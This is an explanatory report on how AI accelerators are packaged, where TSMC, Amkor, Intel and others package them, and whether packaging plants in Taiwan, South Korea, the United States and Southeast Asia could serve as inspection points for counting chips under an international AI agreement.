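# The spread of chip packaging to Southeast Asia and India, and its effect on monitoring AI chip production

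## How AI chips are packaged and what a monitoring point is

Semiconductor packaging, which the industry calls assembly and test, is the last stage of chipmaking. A fabrication plant, or fab, first prints many copies of a circuit on a round slice of silicon called a wafer. Another plant cuts the wafer into pieces, called dies, and mounts them in packages that protect them and connect them to a circuit board. It also tests that they work. Chip companies have sent most of this work to Asia since the 1960s, and they are now building or enlarging plants in Malaysia, Vietnam and India.

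Where chips are packaged has begun to matter to people who design international agreements on artificial intelligence. Large AI models run on AI accelerators, which are data-centre processors such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Most accelerators need an exacting kind of packaging that few plants can do, and several proposals for an AI agreement would have inspectors count new accelerators at those plants. Whether the spread of packaging to Southeast Asia and India would weaken such a count depends on which plants there can package AI accelerators, when and at what volume they can do it, who owns them, and whether their host countries would let inspectors in.

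### From wafer to tested package

An accelerator is assembled from parts made by different companies. TSMC of Taiwan, the largest foundry (a company that makes wafers to other firms' designs), usually makes the processor dies. A memory maker supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in small stacks that sit beside the processor.

Plants test the dies before cutting the wafer. According to SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, the plant touches a probe card, a board covered in fine needles, to the wafer and sends current and signals through the dies. In a step called burn-in, it also heats the wafer and raises the voltage so that weak dies fail early. Large processor dies fail often. For Nvidia's B200, which uses two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes that between 40 and 70 per cent of the dies on a wafer are good. The plant then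 saws the wafer apart and sends only the good dies on to the next step.

The memory maker meanwhile builds the HBM. It makes copper-filled vertical channels through each memory die, adds microscopic solder bumps, grinds the dies thin and stacks them on a controller die. A stack can hold up to 16 memory dies (TechInsights, *Towering Memory*). Only Micron, Samsung and SK hynix make HBM (Semiconductor Engineering, *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars*). One unrepairable defect in a die ruins the whole stack (Semiconductor Engineering, *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*), so the makers test dies before stacking them. SK hynix also tests each finished stack so that bad memory doesn't take up expensive space in the final package (ServeTheHome).

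TSMC joins the processor and the memory in a process it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The process depends on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between the dies. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes how the interposer was made for what was then the main version of CoWoS. TSMC takes a blank wafer, etches deep, narrow holes part of the way through it, lines them with insulation and fills them with copper. It then adds several layers of copper wiring on top, followed by tiny copper pillars tipped with solder. The interposer has no transistors, but making one takes much the same lithography, etching and polishing as the wiring layers of an ordinary chip. This gives foundries an advantage over contract packagers (OSATs), the companies that assemble and test chips for others, which had to buy their interposers or silicon bridges from a foundry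 when they offered something similar.

In the next step, called chip-on-wafer, a bonding machine places the good processor dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer, and an oven melts the solder to attach them. The plant fills the gaps underneath with resin, moulds more resin around the dies and polishes the top flat. It then turns the wafer over and grinds the interposer down to about 100 micrometres, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper, to expose the buried copper on the back. That copper will carry power to the chip and signals between the chip and the rest of the server.

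In the wafer-on-substrate step, the plant adds larger solder bumps to the wafer's ground-down back, dices the wafer into individual units and solders each one to a substrate, the layered board that forms the base of the package. In the final test, as SK hynix describes it, the plant presses the package into a socket, stresses it again with heat and voltage, checks its functions against the datasheet, marks it with a laser and inspects it for cracks and missing solder balls. The accelerator goes to a company that builds servers only after this test.

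### How ordinary packaging differs

Most chips don't need this kind of packaging. In wire bonding, the oldest common method, a machine runs fine metal wires from the edges of a die to the contacts of its package. In the other common method, flip-chip, the die has solder bumps on its face. The plant turns the die over, sets it on a substrate, heats it until the bumps melt, and fills the gap between the die and substrate with resin. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, a wide range of companies sell flip-chip packaging as a service. A laptop memory chip or phone processor is usually packaged using one of these methods or a combination of them.

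CoWoS also uses flip-chip, both to attach dies to the interposer and to attach the interposer to the substrate. It differs from conventional packaging mainly in how closely the connections sit. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports that ASE, the Taiwanese contract packager, puts the density of connections in one of its advanced packages at about 50 times that of traditional flip-chip, and at more than 200 times with silicon bridges. At such densities, a speck of dust or a slight misplacement that an ordinary package would tolerate can break a connection. The buildings therefore differ too. Conventional assembly lines keep the air clean, but to looser standards than a fab. Intel's advanced packaging plant in New Mexico, on a site that once made wafers, works much more like a fab, with robots on overhead tracks carrying the work between tools in closed pods (Intel, 2026).

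A failed package also costs much more. When an ordinary package fails, the plant usually loses one die, worth between a few dollars and some tens of dollars. When an accelerator package fails its test, nobody can recover the processor dies or the memory inside. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the memory at $2,900 and the processor dies at $900, so each failure destroys about $3,800 of good parts and wastes the packaging work. Epoch AI spreads that loss over the units that pass by dividing the cost of the parts by the share of packages that work. If 80 per cent work, the parts for each good unit cost $3,800 ÷ 0.8, or $4,750, of which $950 is waste. That is close to Epoch AI's central estimate of $1,000, which has a range of $420 to $1,700.

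Skill at this stage is therefore worth a lot of money, and TSMC is very good at it. TrendForce writes that the company reported in 2026 that its current large CoWoS packages consistently pass at rates above 98 per cent. At the B200's prices, that would cut the loss from failed packages to less than $80 a unit. A newcomer with a pass rate of 80 per cent would have to make up a difference of nearly $900 on each chip, and few customers would supply scarce memory on those terms. This difference is a stronger reason than trade secrets to expect accelerator packaging to spread slowly.

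### Bridges instead of a full interposer

Intel's alternative to an interposer, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), connects dies with small pieces of silicon embedded in the substrate. An interposer has to extend beneath all the dies, but dense wiring matters mostly where two dies face each other. Each EMIB bridge lies under the edges of two neighbouring dies and carries the traffic between them, while the rest of the package uses the substrate's coarser wiring. A large package can contain more than 20 bridges, according to GeekRadar's *Intel's 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026). EMIB-T, the version Intel intends for large AI packages, also brings power up through the bridges.

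EMIB saves silicon and money by leaving out the full interposer. TrendForce judges that it could cost less than CoWoS if Intel can match TSMC's consistency, but that its performance and reliability at scale are not yet fully proven. One problem is that the substrate expands and bends as the plant heats and cools it. The larger the substrate, the more easily its contacts shift out of line with those on the dies.

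CoWoS and EMIB are more similar than the companies' marketing suggests, since the CoWoS variant that Nvidia uses for the B200 also relies on small silicon bridges. The industry measures CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers per month, but an EMIB line has no full interposers, so an inspector there would have to count something else, such as substrates or finished packages.

### Why assembly went to Southeast Asia

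In the mid-1960s, assembly made up most of a chip's cost, and workers did it largely by hand. According to *Going Off-Shore*, an account on the site Chip History, the Californian chipmaker Fairchild wanted an alternative to the automated lines its larger rivals were building, and Robert Noyce sent two colleagues to Hong Kong, where labour cost 12 cents an hour. Other American firms moved assembly abroad for the same reason. Finished wafers are small, light and valuable, so a company could fly them across the Pacific for assembly and fly the chips back for far less than it saved on wages.

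The Malaysian state of Penang sought this business. By the end of the 1960s it had lost its free port status, a quarter of its workforce was unemployed, and income per head had fallen 12 per cent below the national average (Athukorala 2017, *Global Productions Sharing and Local Entrepreneurship in Developing Countries*). On the advice of American consultants, the state government chose electronics, partly because the industry needed many workers and partly because it would not spoil the beaches for tourists. It opened its first free trade zone in 1972 and aimed it at industries that ship by air. The chief minister led delegations to Silicon Valley, Germany and Japan to recruit firms. Firms in the Malaysian zones got tariff exemptions, tax holidays and tighter controls on labour organisation (InvestPenang, *How Malaysia Fostered a Semiconductors Industry That Brought in Investors*). National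 Semiconductor had arrived in 1971, and Intel, Advanced Micro Devices and Hewlett Packard came in the same decade.

Chip companies had little fear of losing secrets this way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says they regarded packaging as low-value "back-end" work. In the mid-2000s, engineers made up only 6 per cent of the staff of a typical assembly plant, compared with about a quarter of the direct workers in a fab, according to Brown and Linden's *Semiconductor Engineers in a Global Economy*. Penang has since become very good at this work, and Malaysia now has about 13 per cent of the world market for assembly, testing and packaging. But Penang's business is still mostly wire bonding, flip-chip and final testing, according to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington.

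Most contract packaging plants handle chips for products such as cars, phones and appliances, so a new plant in the region may have nothing to do with AI. CSIS's *CHIPS+ and Semiconductor Packaging* draws on an industry directory that listed 373 contract packaging sites in 2021, including 111 in China and 107 in Taiwan.

The industry uses "advanced packaging" for several techniques that aren't necessarily used for accelerators, so the term alone doesn't show that a plant packages AI chips. *Advanced Packaging and the Future of Moore's Law*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, values the advanced packaging market at $30.4 billion in 2020, before the boom in AI chips. By comparison, Epoch AI's estimates imply that packaging AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost roughly $4 billion in 2024. It is more useful to find out whether a plant packages large processor dies together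 with HBM.

Shivakumar and Borges point out that automation has reduced the labour in advanced packaging and that margins are higher, so the low wages that brought Fairchild to Hong Kong are less of an attraction. Accelerator packaging may therefore follow the older trade less closely, though Southeast Asia still offers experienced technicians, existing suppliers and willing governments.

### What makes a monitoring point

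A monitoring point is a stage or site where inspectors could count AI chips or check what a plant makes. The argument for having one is that chips are hard to find later. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping violations in monitored data centres, making sure that new chips go to those data centres, and finding hidden data centres. Smaller hidden sites are harder to detect. But if inspectors can follow every new chip from the factory, they only need to search for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think following new chips is feasible today because there are only a handful of advanced fabs, HBM producers and accelerator packaging plants. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes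 packaging and testing among the stages to monitor.

Monitoring of chip packaging could be modeled on nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) picks out "key measurement points" in a nuclear plant, where material is in a form that inspectors can measure as it enters, leaves or sits in storage. Inspectors also measure the plant's waste and check whether the totals agree. This kind of bookkeeping would suit a packaging plant, because its goods are separate objects that inspectors can count. Processor dies and HBM stacks go in, and working packages and scrap come out. Inspectors would need to watch the scrap because a plant could write off good chips as bad, and it would have far more room to do so if one package in five failed than if one in fifty did.

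Inspectors would need to do more than count chips at the plant door. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits as ways to confirm a chip plant's capacity and detect unauthorised production. It also proposes a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each component as it moved between firms.

Whether a packaging plant can serve as a monitoring point depends on four conditions:

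1. AI chips must pass through it.
2. The sites must be few and known.
3. The chips must be recognisable there.
4. The hosts must admit inspectors.

An accelerator that combines processor dies with HBM must go through accelerator packaging, but a designer can avoid this by using ordinary memory. Inspectors could count accelerators at the chip-on-wafer step, when the result is mounted on a substrate, or at the final test, and a different company may do each. An agreement that named only "packaging plants" would not specify which of these sites inspectors should visit. For CoWoS, the chip-on-wafer step is the natural place to count, because it joins the processor and its memory into one object.

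The number of sites affects how much monitoring costs and how confident inspectors can be in it. Inspectors could be stationed permanently in ten plants, but hardly in 373. They must also know that their list of sites is complete, which it would not be if a conventional plant secretly installed accelerator lines. Such a plant would be hard to hide from its suppliers, because it would have to buy fab-like tools and HBM.

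In 1988, the United States began monitoring the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The factory still made a permitted missile that resembled the banned SS-20, so inspectors had trouble telling them apart. According to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, negotiators agreed on equipment to weigh, measure and image any railcar large enough to hold a missile, so that inspectors could work out the length and diameter of its contents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* reports that the Americans also patrolled a 4.7-kilometre perimeter and watched every road vehicle that left. Size is a weaker guide to identifying chips. HBM stacks around a large processor are a strong sign of an accelerator while the dies are exposed on the interposer, but a lid soon covers them. The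 final test could help, because the plant has to switch the chip on and measure what it can do.

The inspections at Votkinsk were reciprocal. The United States and the Soviet Union could each keep up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one plant on the other's territory, according to DTRA, the American agency for arms inspections, and Soviet inspectors were stationed beside a rocket-motor factory in Utah. A country that hosts a foreign company's packaging plant may have no comparable plant abroad that it wants to inspect in return. The plant's owner also has reason to worry, because its methods and failure rates are worth money to competitors. IAEA rules address a similar worry by letting a state request a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors can check what goes in and comes out. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether monitoring packaging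 plants is technically feasible and leave aside commercial and sovereignty objections, so their case for it assumes consent that Malaysia, Vietnam and India would each have to give.

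## Where AI accelerators are packaged now: Taiwan, South Korea and the United States

Most AI accelerators are packaged in Taiwan, at plants run by TSMC and a few contract packagers that work with it, so an inspector counting new accelerators would spend most of their time there. South Korea and the United States package fewer, though companies are building large plants in both. Measuring how fast packaging is spreading requires knowing how much each place does now, but TSMC doesn't publish its capacity.

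AI chips are much easier to find at packaging plants than at fabs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor dies. Nearly every wafer on a CoWoS line therefore carries accelerators, while an inspector at a fab would have to pick them out of a much larger flow of other chips. Epoch AI also estimates that packaging happens about eight weeks before a finished chip ships, so counting chips at that stage would give inspectors some notice of new supply.

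### How analysts estimate TSMC's capacity

At the end of 2023, TSMC could process about 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month. Its capacity rose to between 35,000 and 40,000 a year later, and to between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly five times the 2023 level. Epoch AI took these figures from TrendForce and from SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry. Recent estimates for the end of 2026 mostly fall between 120,000 and 140,000 wafers a month.

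TSMC itself forecast in May 2026 that its CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 per cent a year on average from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce. At 80 per cent a year, capacity would grow about 19-fold over the five years. If TSMC reaches 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, as some in the industry expect, it must have started from about 10,600 or fewer in 2022, which fits the estimate for late 2023. But "more than 80 per cent" is too imprecise to resolve the smaller disagreements between analysts.

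Many of the published figures come from TSMC's equipment suppliers, which can work out roughly how many wafers the new lines will handle if they know how many machines TSMC has ordered. TechSpot linked a 2024 forecast to TSMC's talks with its suppliers, which probably included GPTC and Scientech, two makers of machines that treat wafers with liquid chemicals. Chen and Chen also relied on equipment suppliers in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*. Chen (2026) reports the figure of 200,000 wafers for 2027 in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, but calls it market chatter. At the time, the equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide its orders among them. They need at least seven to nine months to deliver, so their order books are a fair guide only to the coming year.

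Other figures are second-hand. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) repeats an estimate that institutional investors gave to a Taiwanese newspaper. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) draws on Korean, Chinese and Taiwanese press reports, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) is a machine-assisted summary of an article on a Taiwanese news site. When such articles agree, their information may all come from the same supplier.

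Epoch AI provides a partial check on the capacity figures using chip sales. It estimates how many accelerators each designer sold, converts them into interposer wafers using assumed sizes and failure rates, and compares the result with capacity. It estimates that 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers were available for chips that shipped in 2025, and that the four big designers used more than nine-tenths of them. Capacity figures that were much too low would imply that the chips sold needed more wafers than were available, while figures that were much too high would imply that TSMC had idle lines while its customers were queuing. The check is only as reliable as the failure rates, which Epoch AI had to estimate.

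Forecasts are much less reliable than estimates of past capacity. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) and, half a year later, the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES both forecast far less capacity for the end of 2026 than TSMC now seems to have. TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked, OSAT Partners Step up* (2025) gives a much higher figure, and *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026), a release from the market research firm IDC, gives a similar one. The table lists forecasts of TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity for 2026, most of them for the end of the year.

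| Date of forecast | Source | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | TechSpot | 140,000–150,000 |
| December 2024 | TrendForce | 90,000 |
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | 88,000 |
| December 2025 | TrendForce | 120,000–130,000 |
| March 2026 | Zeng | 125,000 |
| June 2026 | TrendForce | 120,000–140,000 |
| August 2026 | TrendForce | 130,000–140,000 |
| September 2026 | AsiaAI.FYI | 130,000 |

In mid-2025, DIGITIMES expected Nvidia's growth to slow and American export restrictions to cut accelerator sales to China, which seemed sensible at the time. It therefore forecast that TSMC's capacity would grow by only 26 per cent in 2026. That growth rate implies about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, which was right, but the capacity figure for 2026 now looks about a third too low.

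Some of the remaining differences come from what people count. When capacity nearly doubles in a year, the year-end figure is much higher than the year's average. TrendForce reported in August that Nvidia had reserved 800,000 to 850,000 of TSMC's CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half the year's total. If capacity rose steadily from about 70,000 to 135,000 wafers a month, TSMC could process about 1.23 million over the year, and Nvidia's share would be about two-thirds. Phone chips also complicate the count. DIGITIMES expected Apple's A20 phone processor to use a different TSMC package that also needs chip-on-wafer capacity, so an inspector couldn't assume that every bonding machine in a TSMC plant was making accelerators.

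The plants are few and well known. TSMC's main sites for this expansion are at Zhunan in northern Taiwan, at Chiayi, and at Tainan in the south, where it bought a factory from the display maker Innolux. TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* (January 2026) reported that TSMC would add a second plant at Tainan and devote both to CoWoS. To keep up with this growth, an inspectorate would mostly need more staff at the same few sites.

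### The share outside TSMC and the share outside Taiwan

Chen and Chen report that ASE, Amkor and the Taiwanese foundry UMC also have capacity. They put TSMC's 2026 capacity at 127,000 wafers a month and the other companies' at 40,000, or about 24 per cent of the total. In June 2026 the investors estimated 120,000 to 140,000 wafers for TSMC and another 50,000 to 60,000 for contract packagers. At the midpoints of those ranges, the contract packagers' share is about 30 per cent.

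Most of this capacity, which is a quarter to a third of the total, is still in Taiwan. ASE and SPIL, a packager in the same group, are both Taiwanese. TrendForce's December 2025 article cites equipment makers who expected ASE's CoWoS capacity to more than triple, to between 20,000 and 25,000 wafers a month. If nearly all of that is in Taiwan, although ASE also has plants in Malaysia, then 15,000 to 20,000 of Chen and Chen's 40,000 wafers remain for everyone else, or 9 to 12 per cent of the total. The same subtraction from the investors' estimate leaves 16 to 19 per cent.

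Some of that remainder is also in Taiwan. UMC is based there, and StatementDog's *艾克爾 (AMKR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of Amkor's July 2026 investor call, records that the American company is adding cleanroom space and equipment in Taiwan. On these figures, Taiwan has at least four-fifths, and perhaps nine-tenths, of the capacity that the estimates cover.

The estimates leave out some capacity and may count some twice. A total of interposer wafers doesn't include Intel's EMIB lines. DIGITIMES includes SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company with orders from Huawei, among the makers of what it calls CoWoS-like packages, so its wider count covers some capacity in China. Some contract packagers only mount TSMC's finished interposers on substrates. If an analyst counts that work as capacity and adds it to TSMC's, the same wafer is counted twice.

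DIGITIMES expected only about 8 per cent of high-end accelerators to use CoWoS-like packages in 2025, although it put such packages at 28 per cent of capacity for 2026. The figures cover different years, and other firms were expanding quickly, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that those firms package a smaller share of accelerators than their share of capacity implies.

### What TSMC hands to contract packagers

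ASE, SPIL and Amkor have long done wafer-on-substrate work, the later stage of CoWoS, under licence from TSMC. This arrangement is convenient for monitoring because an inspector at TSMC could count every accelerator after the chip-on-wafer step, and another at the packager could check that the same number arrived.

TSMC kept chip-on-wafer work to itself for longer. When demand forced it to outsource some, it chose SPIL's plant in central Taiwan, according to TrendForce, and ruled out Chinese companies. SPIL's CoWoS-related capacity was then only 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a year, or about 4,000 a month. TSMC first gave SPIL work on CoWoS-S, the version with a full silicon interposer. In December 2025 TSMC was still outsourcing mainly products with simpler wiring and concentrating its own expansion on CoWoS-L, the bridge-based version that Nvidia uses for the B200.

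In August 2026 the Korean newspaper ETNews reported that TSMC had decided to outsource much more chip-on-wafer work to ASE and other companies. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Outsourcing, Boosting Orders for Korean Post-Processing Equipment Makers* gives a similar account. ETNews relied on unnamed sources, who said contract packagers were ordering equipment for new lines and talking to Korean suppliers, chiefly about machines for cutting and bonding wafers and interposers. Those purchases would be odd if TSMC had not made such a decision. As late as March 2026, Zeng described ASE's overflow work from TSMC as mounting packages on substrates and testing dies on the wafer, with packaging from start to finish still to come.

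TrendForce reported in August that ASE and SPIL are also putting part of their 2026 budgets into their own chip-on-wafer lines, independently of TSMC and with backing from customers such as AMD. The chip designer would still buy wafers from TSMC but would send them straight to ASE or SPIL for all the packaging. TSMC would then know how many wafers it had sold, but not how many accelerators were made from them. Inspectors would have to match the good dies that left TSMC with those that reached the packager, and they would also need the memory makers' shipping records.

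For a treaty, the move of chip-on-wafer work to ASE and SPIL matters more than the figure of 24 or 30 per cent. The move adds companies and buildings to monitor at the step where chips are easiest to count. But because the plants are mostly in Taiwan, few more governments would have to agree to the treaty.

The packaging steps may also change. SPIL is leading work on a package for Nvidia that would omit the substrate and mount the interposer directly on the circuit board. If Nvidia adopts it, those chips will skip the wafer-on-substrate step, and inspectors stationed there could not count them. TSMC is developing CoPoS, which builds packages on a panel instead of a wafer. It plans pilot production in mid-2027, and TrendForce expects full production in 2028 or 2029, with Nvidia as the first customer. An agreement that set capacity caps or reporting requirements in wafers per month would need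 another unit by then.

### TSMC and Amkor in Arizona

TSMC already makes advanced processor wafers in Arizona, but many of them still go to Asia for packaging. An American-made processor can therefore cross the Pacific twice before reaching an American data centre, and inspectors would have to track it on both trips.

TSMC intends to close this gap with its own packaging plant. TrendForce's *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact* (2026) reports that the company plans to have the plant by 2029, with capacity for CoWoS and die stacking. TSMC also expects to use CoPoS in Arizona, among other sites. The plans don't include a figure in wafers per month, so the share of TSMC's packaging that would move is not yet known.

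Amkor, the largest contract packager headquartered in the United States, should get there sooner. Its campus in Peoria, near TSMC's Phoenix fabs, should start production in 2028. In June 2026 the two companies signed a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona (TSMC and Amkor, 2026). In an earlier agreement, which TSMC announced, they named CoWoS and InFO as candidate technologies for the site. InFO is a TSMC method that builds the wiring around the dies without a silicon interposer.

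In September 2026 Amkor added a second phase to the campus and raised the planned investment to about $12 billion. The first phase has 33,000 square metres of cleanroom and the second will add 60,000. Amkor expects to begin building the second phase in late 2027 and finish by the end of 2029. It does not give the campus's capacity in wafers, and floor space is a poor guide to it because the campus will do several kinds of packaging and a good deal of testing.

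Amkor told investors in July that customers had committed to the whole first phase of its Arizona campus. In the same month, Nvidia agreed to prepay $1.5 billion for the expansion of packaging and testing in the United States, according to *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Amkor also warned investors that it would use the new plant lightly at first, which would reduce its profits in 2027 and 2028. The Arizona campus could start to affect a count of accelerators in about 2028, and it probably won't package large numbers of them until 2029 or later.

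### Intel in New Mexico

The United States already has one working site for this kind of packaging. Intel's plant at Rio Rancho, north of Albuquerque, includes a fab that fell idle in 2007 and reopened in January 2024 for advanced packaging. According to Ars Technica's *Intel is going all-in on advanced chip packaging* (2026), Intel has put billions of dollars into the site, including $500 million from the CHIPS Act, the American subsidy law for chipmaking. Ars Technica adds that TSMC operates at a far larger scale than Intel. As in Arizona, there is no public figure for the site that can be compared with TSMC's wafer numbers.

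Intel's packaging can handle the parts of an accelerator. TrendForce's *Intel Ramps Up Advanced Packaging* (2026) describes a planned EMIB package of 120 by 120 millimetres that would hold at least 12 stacks of HBM, compared with eight in a typical package of 100 by 100 millimetres. Intel wants to offer a package of 120 by 180 millimetres with up to 24 stacks by 2028, although warping will be harder to control at that size.

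Intel's orders are less certain than its technology. According to AsiaAI.FYI, Intel is offering EMIB-T to companies such as Google and Amazon for the AI chips they design. A big order from either would probably move more accelerator packaging out of Taiwan than any other development now expected before 2028, because Intel already has a plant running, while Amkor's and TSMC's plants in Arizona aren't ready. Some of the work could go to Intel's nearly finished complex in Penang, Malaysia, or to South Korea, where Amkor has set up EMIB lines.

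### Amkor in South Korea

Amkor is the main contract packager of AI chips in South Korea, with campuses at Songdo, near Seoul, and at Gwangju in the south-west. It describes its current AI work as "2.5D" packaging, which places dies side by side on an interposer or on silicon bridges. It also has a cheaper method, high-density fan-out, which connects the dies through thin layers of wiring without an interposer. Amkor expected to start producing four products with each method in 2026. The largest was a data-centre central processor, which sits alongside accelerators in a server but isn't one.

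Amkor's accelerator work is behind its work on the central processor. Sean (2026) writes in *What Does Amkor Do?* that two 2.5D programmes were still waiting to ramp up in the fourth quarter. Amkor's revenue for the three months to the end of September was $1,990.6 million, only $3.6 million more than a year earlier. Weak demand for phone chips held the total down, but accelerator packaging clearly hadn't yet transformed the company.

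Amkor also packages for Intel. ETNews reported that Intel had installed its EMIB process at Amkor's K5 plant in Songdo, which makes South Korea a second country where EMIB packages could be made. The volume is probably small for now. On the July call, Amkor said it expected packaging with bridges to reach high volume only after 2028. If that forecast includes its work for Intel as well as its own designs, K5 will remain a minor source of accelerators for at least two more years.

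Amkor is expanding two sites in South Korea. It is due to finish a new assembly and test building at Songdo by the end of 2026. It broke ground on 19 October 2026 at Gwangju, where it has operated since the 1990s, and tripled its planned investment there to 3 trillion won through 2031. EconoTimes' *Amkor Triples Investment in Gwangju Chip Packaging to 3 Trillion Won* (2026) reports that the new plants will handle chips for AI and high-performance computing. South Korea's industry ministry wants two of the buildings finished in the second half of 2027 and two more in the first half of 2028. As with the American plants, the announcements state the planned investment, jobs and dates, but not how many packages the plants will produce.

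Amkor is also moving system-in-package work, which combines several small chips in one module for products such as phones, from South Korea to its plant in Vietnam. The company says this frees space in its existing Korean buildings for its fast-growing computing business. So at least part of the growth in Vietnam comes from the concentration of AI work in South Korea. A map of new packaging plants that ignored what each one made would wrongly suggest that AI work was moving to Vietnam.

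### SK hynix in Indiana

SK hynix's planned plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, will make HBM. It often appears in lists of American advanced packaging plants, but it will not package accelerators. Kwon (2026) explains in *SK하이닉스, 美서 HBM 첫 생산…인디애나팹 2029년 가동* that the company will make memory wafers in South Korea and send them to Indiana, where workers will stack the dies, then package and test the stacks. The stacks will go to customers in the United States, who will still need to have them joined to a processor.

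SK hynix broke ground on the plant on 27 August 2026. It plans to finish the cleanroom in October 2028 and begin mass production of HBM4E, the generation after its current one, in the second half of 2029. The plant will cost over $4 billion, and the American government is providing up to $450 million in grants and $500 million in loans. Its planned capacity of several hundred thousand memory wafers a year can't be compared with CoWoS capacity, because a memory wafer yields many thin dies that go into stacks, while a CoWoS wafer carries whole accelerators.

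The plant still matters for monitoring. Inspectors could compare the number of memory stacks that memory makers ship with the number that packaging plants receive. A shortfall would suggest that someone was building accelerators at a plant missing from the inspectors' list. SK hynix's stacks now come from South Korea. From 2029 they would come from two countries, and inspectors would also need to track the wafers that travel between them. Together with Amkor in Arizona, the SK hynix plant would also let a company assemble an accelerator in the United States from American-packaged memory and an American-made processor. The chain of custody for those chips would then no longer include a trip to Asia, though it would still include the memory wafers' trip from South Korea.

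### How long the shortage will last

In June 2026 the CoWoS shortage seemed to be coming to an end. Investors cited by TrendForce expected the gap between supply and demand to shrink from about 20 per cent to about 10 per cent by the end of the year. TrendForce's own analysts thought the severe shortage would start to ease by 2027.

Most of the news since then, however, suggests that capacity remains short. In July, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reported that TSMC's chief executive had responded to competition from Intel's EMIB by saying that TSMC still had hardly any capacity to spare. The August press reports still put the shortfall for 2026 at about 20 per cent. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found that supply remained short in the third quarter. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20%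 CoWoS price increase* put the wait for equipment at eight months. It also reported that TSMC was considering raising prices by 20 per cent, which would be unlikely if the company expected to have spare capacity soon.

Forecasts that the shortage would ease have a poor record. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES thought a shortage in 2026 fairly unlikely, but one occurred even though TSMC built far more capacity than DIGITIMES had predicted. The shortage could plausibly ease somewhat in 2027 because TSMC is adding capacity so quickly, but demand has outrun such additions before.

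The packaging shortage at TSMC has led some of its customers to help fund packaging plants elsewhere. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, describes demand spilling over from TSMC to other foundries, contract packagers and overseas fabs. AMD has backed the new lines at ASE and SPIL, and Nvidia's prepayment to Amkor is in effect a loan to a second source. Both companies would rather help a less experienced packager learn than leave processor dies waiting for capacity at TSMC.

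If TSMC were to catch up with demand, customers would have little commercial reason to risk more failed packages at a newer plant. Plants that depend on TSMC's overflow would lose orders first. The American projects are better protected because they have long contracts and subsidies, and because customers want a supply chain that doesn't run through Taiwan.

TSMC's growth makes it hard for other firms to gain share. If it goes from 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000 in 2027, it will add 70,000, more than the current combined capacity of all the other firms in either set of estimates. If those firms stayed at 55,000 wafers a month, their share would fall from about 30 per cent to 22 per cent. To hold it at 30 per cent they would need about 86,000, an increase of more than half in a single year. AsiaAI.FYI reports that TSMC plans to reach 260,000 by 2028, so the other firms would need still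 more capacity to keep their share, just as Amkor's plants in Arizona and Gwangju begin to contribute.

A shift of packaging to Arizona or New Mexico would also be the easiest kind of spread for an AI agreement to cover. The United States would presumably be a party to the agreement, so it could admit inspectors to its own plants and ask for access to Chinese ones in return. South Korea is an American ally with a large stake in the same supply chain. Neither government has agreed to inspections, but an agreement would need both governments' support wherever packaging takes place, because South Korea makes much of the world's HBM and most companies that design accelerators are based in the United States.

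## Intel's advanced packaging complex in Penang

Malaysia has about 13 per cent of the world market for chip packaging, assembly and testing, according to AFP's *Intel to pump extra $208 million into Malaysia* (2025), and Intel has been part of that business since 1972. *Top U.S. chipmaker expanding heavily in Malaysia to meet growing global demand* (Cheng, 2023) reported that the company had 15,000 employees in the country by 2023, 6,000 of them at a chip design centre. Malaysia's plants still mostly package ordinary chips.

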